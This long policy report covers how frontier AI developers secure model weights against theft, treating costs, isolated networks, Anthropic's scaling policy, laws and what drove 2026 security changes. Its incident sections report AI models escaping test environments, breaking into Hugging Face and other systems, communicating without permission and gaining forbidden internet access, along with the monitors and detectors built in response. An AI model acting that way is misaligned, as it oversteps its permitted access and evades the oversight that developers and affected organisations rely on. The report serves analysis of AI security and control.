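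Even a favorable test result goes out of date quickly. Hacktron's researchers failed to build their attack with Claude Opus 4.8, then succeeded with the newer Opus 5. If OpenAI had hired them to test its security with the older model, it might have passed.

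## Why have the strongest measures not been adopted?

To reach RAND's highest security level, a developer would have to run its models on a network with no outside connection, use hardware from suppliers it has vetted, and stop anyone from working alone near the weights. No frontier developer appears to work this way. Developers and their critics attribute this to slower research, long lead times and competition, and some doubt that the strictest measures would achieve much.

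### Anthropic's trial of isolated networks

Isolated networks are awkward for researchers, who cannot download a software package when they need one or use an outside service to fix a bug. Someone may have to inspect experimental results before they leave the network, in case they contain part of the weights. Safety research would suffer too, because people who study a model's internals produce large amounts of data from the weights.

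Anthropic has tried to measure how much the strongest security measures would slow its staff. In April 2026 it chose two "moonshot" security projects, one of which was a mock research environment with extreme security. In May it postponed the first phase to free staff for its wider list of security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

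The delay suggests a shortage of people who can do security work more than a preference for product work, since Anthropic was moving staff from one security project to another. Anthropic's doubt about feasibility is harder to assess because the company did not explain it and had not yet finished the prototype that would test it.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the goal. It had prototyped its key workflows and infrastructure under extreme security and looked at which systems would take longest to change before it could work behind an air gap. Most of the effort went into environments where staff run real workloads to find out how much productivity they lose. Anthropic gave this and other work priority over physical security to the same standard. It also listed the controls it would need and began putting them into its live systems.

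Anthropic now plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Inference is a sensible place to start because a server that answers questions can keep running the same approved code, while researchers often change theirs. Nevo recommended a similar order in 2025, starting with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. However, isolating only inference would leave the weights exposed during training and research, when a spy might want them most.

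The October result suggests that the doubts raised in May were somewhat too pessimistic, at least for inference. But Anthropic has not published the productivity loss it set out to measure, so outsiders still cannot tell whether isolation would slow research by 5 per cent or by half.

### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

Nobody appears to have published a full cost estimate for either level. The closest is Nevo's statement that building full-scale SL5 data centres would require "tens of billions in funding". He was referring to sites that the US government would own and run with private partners, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He did not explain how he reached the figure, which seems to cover entire data centres. These would be expensive even with ordinary security, so the extra cost of SL5 could be much lower.

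The cost of delays is easier to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centres that includes costs, revenue, taxes and the time it takes to start operating. In its example, opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over the site's life, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. The model concerns delays in general, such as waiting for permits and grid connections, but a delay caused by shielding would lose money in the same way. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a year's delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost more than $5 billion.

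A company could avoid much of that loss by planning the shielding before construction starts. The shielding therefore costs far more if the company decides on it late.

The only figure for lost research speed is hypothetical. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines security measures that slow a company down by 10 per cent. He chose the number to make a point about competition. A slowdown of that size would leave a company about five weeks behind after a year. Anthropic has already postponed the initial training of one model by more than a month to improve protection against theft, although its other research could continue in the meantime.

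The real slowdown under SL5 could be much greater than 10 per cent. Thiergart and colleagues call for "productivity-optimised" security standards, which makes sense if developers would otherwise reject them. A company that says strict security would slow its work too much may be right, but outsiders have to trust its judgement until someone publishes measurements.

### Years of lead time

A developer can withdraw an employee's access in an afternoon, but it cannot easily add shielding to a finished building or new protections to chips it has already bought. Arnold (2025) writes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months.

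In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects protection against states to take many years because it needs new hardware, very different computing clusters and repeated testing. He argues that a company that starts too late will have to choose between continuing with a model that spies can steal and losing its lead while it improves its security.

Some of what SL5 requires did not exist when RAND described it in 2024, including the sealed device for holding model weights. A year later, Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. Suppliers are another obstacle. Arnold cites a 2025 report in which the firm Gladstone AI warned that Chinese parts could give spies access and that China's dominance of the hardware supply chain left developers without alternatives.

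Lead time convincingly explains why nobody has reached SL5, but it explains the gaps at lower levels much less well. RAND thought in 2024 that companies could carry out its seven priority measures within a year, yet more than two years later Anthropic's published controls cover most of them only in part. Preventing OpenAI engineers from reading the code of projects they were not working on did not require a new building.

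Long lead times are also a reason to start early. If the work takes three years, a developer that began when RAND published its report in May 2024 would finish in mid-2027, while one that begins in December 2026 would finish in December 2029, at the end of the SL5 Task Force's target period.

A company might hesitate to spend heavily on protection it may never need. Nevo therefore recommends developing the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them all yet. He argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. If he is right, worries about slowing research can justify not operating under SL5 today, but they cannot justify failing to prepare for it. Preparation would still take money and skilled staff.

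### Speed and security at OpenAI

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, blames competition. According to The Indian Express, he wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat is America's greatest adversaries.

That is one former employee's opinion, but other OpenAI staff had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They argued that the company's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about its technology.

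In 2023 Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the memo described his concern that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He showed it to some of the board after a hacker broke in that year and obtained details of GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker got no further than company-wide Slack channels. If so, the model weights were safe, but any employee could read details of the company's most important model.

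Frenkel and colleagues reported in The New York Times that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The employees said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to the reporters, who saw messages describing these concerns. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

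If their account is accurate, managers considered a particular warning and put the release date first. Their account does not prove that more monitoring would have prevented the attack. Two employees also told the newspaper that managers dismissed staff questions about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, or acted on them too slowly.

OpenAI disputes this general assessment. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the New York Times that OpenAI kept improving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster".

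By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. DePue's "can't" is therefore too strong, since OpenAI was able to slow down for security. But it made its largest sacrifices after its agents had attacked another company and while regulators and the press were watching.

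Competition is only part of the explanation at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told Frenkel and colleagues that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, although he thought other AI companies were not much better. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, said OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a research lab that had grown extremely fast and focused on beating its competitors. Rapid growth can weaken security even when managers care about it, because companies add staff, software and offices faster than they can check them.

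Even a well-run company would have poor incentives. Nevo points out that a developer bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its models. If a foreign government planted a backdoor to use in a future war, the developer's profits might not suffer at all in peacetime. A developer also risks falling behind if it pays for strong security and its competitors don't.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the failure to adopt stronger security a tragedy of the commons. Security measures that slow research by 10 per cent may hurt a company if its competitors do not adopt them, but he argues that the United States would benefit if every company did. He thinks keeping 90 per cent of the country's research speed as an advantage is better than losing the whole advantage to theft.

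He exaggerates the danger of going without the measures by assuming that rivals would immediately steal everything. Rivals would also need computers and engineers to use what they stole. But his argument works with a weaker assumption. If the measures stopped all theft, they would be worth a 10 per cent slowdown as long as theft would otherwise have erased more than a tenth of the country's advantage. They would probably stop only some of it, so the potential loss from theft would have to be larger to justify the same slowdown.

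### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under earlier versions, the company committed to having adequate safeguards in place before it trained or released more dangerous models, and to pausing if it did not. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

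The table shows the parts of the policy that bear on theft.

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Significantly help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models | Security roughly in line with SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
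| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete "moonshot" security projects; keep central records of AI development and use AI to search them for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4; controls on all insiders, including the chief executive |

The last row shows the biggest difference. Anthropic plans to explore "unprecedented levels of security" before or around the time its models can automate research, but it could complete this work without protecting the model. For now, Anthropic would apply this row to a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

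Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

When it announced its new policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had implemented ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of proving that a model had crossed a danger threshold. To show how hard the higher levels could be, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

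That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason to make SL4 conditional. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry, and the announcement gives no comparable evidence that one company could not reach it on its own.

In an appendix, Anthropic says it would still delay AI development for safety if it had, or was about to have, a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. It would also delay if it had not yet matched its leading competitors and had strong evidence that all of them could show they had contained catastrophic risk. If a single competitor introduced a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it but might not delay.

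These commitments do not cover a close race in which some competitors have weak security. Anthropic believes that no frontier developer can stop the best state hackers, so it will probably face this situation unless it gains a clear lead. The policy allows Anthropic to delay anyway but does not commit it to delaying.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments but did not lower its existing protections. They note that the old commitments also depended on what competitors did. However, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower, and it now starts from a lower one that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

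They first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's new policy, but came to think that admitting constraints was better than leaving in place promises the company would not keep. They also value the extra information Anthropic now publishes, but worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Competition is a poor explanation for why it didn't, because the commitment would have been relatively cheap and Anthropic could have made it whatever its competitors did. It might also have helped the isolated-network project, which lost staff time to other security work less than three months later.

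Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, retains the industry recommendations and the appendix on competitors. The policy change is probably more a result of the obstacles to strong security than a cause of them, because Anthropic was not protecting its weights against states under the old policy either. But the change removed one source of pressure to overcome them.

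### Can any company stop a determined state?

Some people think the strongest measures would fail against the attackers they are designed for. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who estimated that even if a private company ran a crash security programme, China could probably steal the weights of a highly advanced model if that were its top priority. The expert thought it would take something like a government project to bring the chance below 10 per cent. The estimate dates from 2024, and Aschenbrenner does not name the expert or explain the calculation.

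Governments have trouble protecting their own secrets too. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that classified nuclear weapons systems are not immune to cyberattacks, even though they run on air-gapped networks. Arnold calls it "a recipe for failure" to ask commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state.

They may be right about an operation that a leading state prioritises above almost everything else. But even the leading states can mount only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer at SL4 would probably stop most of their routine OC4 operations, so a state would have to use one of its few OC5 operations on that developer. The same defences would also keep out most criminals and weaker states. Keeping out criminals matters because a gang that stole a dangerous model might sell it to terrorists, whereas a government would have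 reasons to keep it away from them.

Imperfect security can also be valuable because it can delay theft, even if a state would eventually get through. To use invented numbers, if a developer had a 50 per cent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and better defences reduced that to 20 per cent, the chance of keeping the weights safe for two years would rise from 25 to 64 per cent.

Aschenbrenner argues that American developers only have to stay ahead of the effort China is actually making, which he thought in 2024 was still far below its maximum. But if China made AI its top intelligence priority, that effort could grow much faster than a developer could build a secure data centre. The argument that no company can stop a state is therefore a better reason for governments to help than for developers to accept weak security.

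### Does theft matter if rivals can catch up anyway?

Some also doubt that thieves would gain enough to justify the cost of stopping them. For example, if freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four months, someone who steals a newly released closed model gets it only four months before they could download an equally good one.

Rivals can also train on a closed model's answers without stealing its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven laboratories in China of doing this since February. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, or about 1.6 million a day. At the peak, Alibaba allegedly used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to send nearly three million requests a day.

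According to Anthropic, Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then used the results to help train its own Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another. These are Anthropic's accusations against a competitor, though it says it attributes the campaigns to Alibaba with high confidence.

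The case for spending billions on protecting a model's weights is arguably weaker if rivals can copy its abilities through the developer's website, a method called distillation. This applies only to models that rivals can query. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public, and an unreleased research model would be even harder to reach. Someone who stole a model's weights would also get the model itself, while distillation produces a different model that may have learned only some of the original's abilities.

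The scale of Alibaba's alleged campaign shows how much a well-equipped rival wants Claude's abilities. Alibaba has strong models of its own and can download those that other developers publish, but according to Anthropic, it still maintained thousands of fake accounts to learn from Claude.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses this argument to explain its security. It may still influence how much they spend, but there is little public evidence that it does.

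A lead of a few months could also become much more valuable. At Anthropic's threshold for automated research, AI progress would be twice as fast as it was from 2018 to 2024, so four months would bring eight months' worth of progress at the old pace. If a more powerful research model tripled the pace, as AI Lab Watch expects, four months would bring a year's worth. Published models might then fall further behind, because their makers would not have the same automated researchers.

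Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that China will steal an automated AI researcher just as progress takes off. China could then start automating its own research at once, even if it had been far behind. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have a reasonable margin for making advanced AI safe with a lead of one or two years, but no room for caution with a lead of one or two months.

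A thief with far fewer computers than the developer would gain less from stealing a model that automates research, because automated researchers need computing power to run and to do experiments. But China might be able to build enough. The case for SL4 or SL5 is therefore weakest for a model that customers can already use and that others will soon match, and strongest for an internal model that speeds up research. A developer will not know exactly when it will have such a model, but it will need to start designing the building that houses it before then.

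## What has pushed developers to do more?

Despite these obstacles, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their security several times in 2026. The order of events helps rule out some causes, because a law or an incident cannot explain a change that came before it. The largest documented changes followed incidents and increases in model capability. Laws, voluntary agreements and investors have had much less visible effect so far.

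Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have reason to credit their own foresight rather than an embarrassing failure. The dates of security changes are therefore often a better guide to their causes than the companies' stated motives.

### More capable models

Anthropic began its company-wide security push in early April 2026, more than three months before anyone disclosed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. It did so because Mythos was worth stealing and the company's monitoring could no longer keep up with its AI agents. Anthropic also says it was adding infrastructure so quickly that security had to grow at the same pace.

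Anthropic gave these reasons only on 31 August, when it had an interest in showing that it had acted early. But in May the company postponed its work on isolated networks to put more people on other security improvements, which supports its account of the timing. Contractors also misused a key to Mythos Preview in April, which may have added urgency, although Anthropic doesn't list it as a reason.

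Anthropic had also taken its previous big step in response to a model's capabilities. It introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, contains a rule of this kind. A model reaches the framework's Critical threshold for hacking if, without much human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

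On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this threshold. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

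This is good evidence that a threshold set in advance can change what a company does. OpenAI wrote the rule more than two years before it had a model that might trigger it, then followed the rule at some cost. It acted when it suspected that Astra was capable enough to trigger the rule, without waiting for proof.

The threshold made it clearer when OpenAI had to act than what it had to build. AI Lab Watch had criticised the company for not defining its Critical security standard, and OpenAI worked out many of the detailed requirements for its research systems only in the summer of 2026.

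The safeguards for the lower threshold, High, had not been enough to protect OpenAI's own tests. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and a research model of comparable scale was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face that July.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July, said so publicly the next day and promised a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, according to OpenAI (2026).

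In response, OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model involved and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns before.

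OpenAI also required its new monitoring, including the 30-minute target for alerts, for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams.

The new monitoring might well have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. The next incident may involve different behaviour that the monitor is less likely to catch.

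An alert also has to reach someone who understands it. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one OpenAI team noticed agents communicating without permission and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this behavior was. OpenAI has since begun writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or let it restart. It wants severe alerts to eventually shut down the activity automatically.

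OpenAI has given different explanations for these changes. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though according to Fortune it also said the incident had underlined their urgency. Eight days later, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities.

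OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the incident, before it reached its conclusion about Astra, so Astra's test results cannot have caused the restrictions. It introduced the requirement to monitor all of Astra's tool use on 7 August, when it reached that conclusion. Either the incident or the conclusion about Astra could have led to the two-week training pause.

The two causes are connected because the incident was also evidence of the models' capability, and harder to dismiss than a test score. Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that it showed the company had underestimated how well its models could hack real systems.

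### How one company's incident changed another

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar failures of its own. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing records of past tests. It went through 141,006 runs and found the three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, so Anthropic might have taken much longer to find them without OpenAI's announcement.

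Anthropic then fixed problems that its spring security push had missed. Besides pausing outside hacking tests, it built a detector that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The detector blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a similar detector for them.

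In early August, Meta disclosed an incident in which a model it was developing hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

All of these incidents involved models escaping, and most of the fixes address that problem. Some also help prevent theft, since weights are harder to steal from a machine with no internet access. But nobody has publicly reported the theft of a leading closed model's weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither company has had a comparable public shock over theft, the danger that RAND's levels describe.

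### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice on general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

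The code requires a company to write down which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The company must then adopt measures that meet a set of objectives, such as protecting unreleased weights and reducing insider threats, though it may substitute other measures that achieve the same thing.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents. Under California's law, the plan must cover how the company secures unreleased model weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. New York amended its law to follow California's closely.

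| Law | Main security duty | Who checks or enforces | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Adequate protection; signatories of the code name the attackers they aim to stop | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | The state attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
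| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar plan | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. These could reveal whether a company does what it claims, which outsiders can rarely tell today. But if the auditors only check a company against its own plan, one with an undemanding plan can pass.

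None of these laws appears to require a particular RAND security level. The EU came closest with a March 2025 draft of its code, which set RAND's SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum. The final version lets each signatory set its own security goal, but that goal must still cover roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

Anthropic signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard does not require defences against sophisticated insiders. This may still comply with the code, which does not specify how capable an insider the defences must stop and so leaves considerable room for interpretation.

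The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a freely downloadable model is more capable. This makes sense because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. But it means a developer's duties under this commitment could end as soon as a competitor releases a better model for free download.

The laws also treat theft differently. Signatories of the EU code must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a spy could copy a frontier model without triggering that part of the law. Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law in June 2026 that would drop this condition and count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

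The American penalties are small for companies of this size. At its October run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $68 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's pace in the third quarter.

So far, though, there is little evidence that the laws have improved defences. The European Commission sent information requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers took effect, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited a legal duty as a reason for the security changes they announced that month. California's law had been in effect for almost two months when Anthropic made its promise of stronger security conditional on its competitors in February 2026. The laws may still have helped in ways the companies did not mention, for example by making managers put their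 security plans in writing.

### Pressure from Congress

Members of Congress have mostly obtained information from developers. On 10 August, Greg Casar led a letter asking Anthropic about its three incidents. The company replied two weeks later and disclosed how long the earliest break-in had gone undetected.

In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called Anthropic's reply insufficient because the company had not released its logs or said how often models used internally had left their permitted environments in the past year. He also asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs until METR had finished an independent review, as OpenAI had held back its largest run while checking its safeguards. Anthropic had already announced most of its repairs, so the second letter cannot have caused those.

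Lawmakers also stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the summer's incidents, according to Rep. Lieu's office. A kill switch might limit the damage if a dangerous model escaped, but it would not stop a copy running on a thief's computers.

### Voluntary agreements

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. An outside auditor with full access could answer many questions that the companies' own reports leave open, such as how many people can access the model weights. But a company can sign the accord without changing any of its defences, and no developer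 appears to have attributed a specific security improvement to it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. OpenAI has since described a first phase of such assessments. Amodei had also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share filing that Anthropic will accept the evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

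On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems to assess both models and safety measures, Daily Sabah reports. These evaluators could notice weak security while doing this work. But someone who studies whether a model behaves well isn't necessarily qualified to judge whether a spy could copy it, and evaluators with internal access are also potential insider threats.

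### Help and pressure from government

Former officials think the US government should help developers and push them harder. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and was later a deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". According to Free Press Journal (2026), Brianna Rosen, who judged both companies to be below SL3, wants them to have classified threat assessments and specialised government expertise.

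Classified briefings could help security teams decide which weaknesses to fix first. An intelligence agency may know which company a foreign service is targeting and what methods it is using, while the company sees only its own network. Briefings would help less when a company already knows about a weakness but has decided that fixing it would slow research too much.

Companies can also hire people with intelligence experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The report came out in late November, about six weeks after the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a conference room, but the hiring may have begun before the arrest.

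### Lessons from other dangerous industries

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) considers what a requirement like the one Neuberger demands should look like, drawing on seven American security regimes, including ones for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. Government agencies or industry groups set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate security.

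Mitch and colleagues found that such regimes depend on four things:

- an authority with enough power, money and expertise;
- clear security requirements;
- checks on whether companies meet them, such as audits;
- consequences for companies that do not.

When one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and more gaps appear. The researchers also advise matching requirements to each company's risk and resources, and consulting the affected companies.

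California's law provides for an authority and penalties, but it requires neither regular audits nor anything beyond a company's own plan. The White House accord has auditors but no penalties. The EU has some form of all four, though each company still chooses which attackers to defend against.

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to improve security at AI developers. The ratings below are their judgements.

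| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval that developers need before they can sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Only the first is likely to produce industry-wide defences against states. Congress would have to pass a law, and a new institute in the Department of Commerce would enforce it. Developers of high-risk models would register them, submit security plans, and face inspections and government break-in tests. The institute could fine a company that fell short, or suspend its operations.

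The main argument against this approach is that strict rules could slow innovation, shut out small firms and weaken American companies against foreign competitors. But a common standard would ease developers' fear of losing ground to American rivals that spend less on security. Some fear of losing ground would remain, because the rules would not cover Chinese developers.

Requiring approval for federal sales would be easier to introduce, but a developer could avoid it by giving up government contracts. An industry group would understand the practical problems, but might set low standards to keep its members. Under the last option, the government could share intelligence with developers, run break-in tests and open its staff-vetting programmes to them. This help would matter most for background checks, which Thiergart and colleagues doubt companies can do well enough alone.

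Mitch and colleagues consider strict government rules reasonable if frontier models could eventually cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements reasonable if the risk is smaller. Anthropic itself warns in its share filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", CBS News reports.

### Investors, customers and insurers

There is no direct evidence that the prospect of a share sale influenced Anthropic's spring security push. The push began about two months before Anthropic (2026) announced, on 1 June, that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration to regulators. However, companies prepare for such sales well in advance, so the prospect of one could have had some influence.

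Anthropic's filing shows that the company worries about security failures for commercial reasons. In it, Anthropic warns investors about job applicants with false identities and employees under outside pressure. It also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If Anthropic believes this, it has a financial interest in its competitors' security as well as its own.

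Anthropic's new shareholders will have little power to demand better security. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters to a company owned by the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares, and a theft could lower the share price, but they could not force the company to spend more on protecting its weights, or easily force it to spend less.

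National-security agencies provide the clearest evidence that customers can push developers to strengthen security. Their version of Claude runs in Amazon's classified clouds, so a buyer that insists on strong protection can get it, at least for its own copy of a model.

There is little public evidence on whether insurers have pushed developers to do more. They could in principle charge developers with weak security more, or refuse to cover them. But insurance against the theft of a frontier model is hard to price because there are so few past cases.

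### Which causes came before a change

Real security changes followed more capable models and public incidents. The other pressures have mostly produced documents, answers and promises.

| Possible cause | What followed | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Anthropic's push in April; OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August | Strong: the dates fit, and OpenAI was following a rule it had already written |
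| Public incidents | OpenAI's restrictions on research systems; Anthropic's new detectors and stronger isolation | Strong: both companies acted within weeks and fixed related weaknesses |
| National-security customers | Claude Gov in classified clouds | Good, but limited to particular copies |
| Letters from Congress | More information about Anthropic's incidents | Good for disclosure; no security change clearly followed |
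| Embedded-evaluator pledges | A first phase of assessments at OpenAI | Partly carried out; not a test of protection against theft |
| EU and state laws | Duties to plan, publish and report | Weak: neither company cited them for its changes in August |
| White House accord | Promises of controls and audits | None visible so far |
| Share sale | Warnings to investors | Weak: Anthropic's main security push came first |

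The laws and the accord have had less time to work. The EU could not fine a developer under these rules until August 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits start a year after that. A large EU fine for poor security could change how companies weigh the cost of stronger defences, but it could also lead them to do only what regulators can easily check.

More capable models and public incidents tend to push companies into action late. A developer often learns how capable a model is only after training it, and an incident becomes public only after the harm has begun. Companies then still have time to withdraw permissions or cut off internet access, as both companies did, but not to redesign chips or build secure data centres. A law with a fixed deadline could therefore help most with these longer projects.
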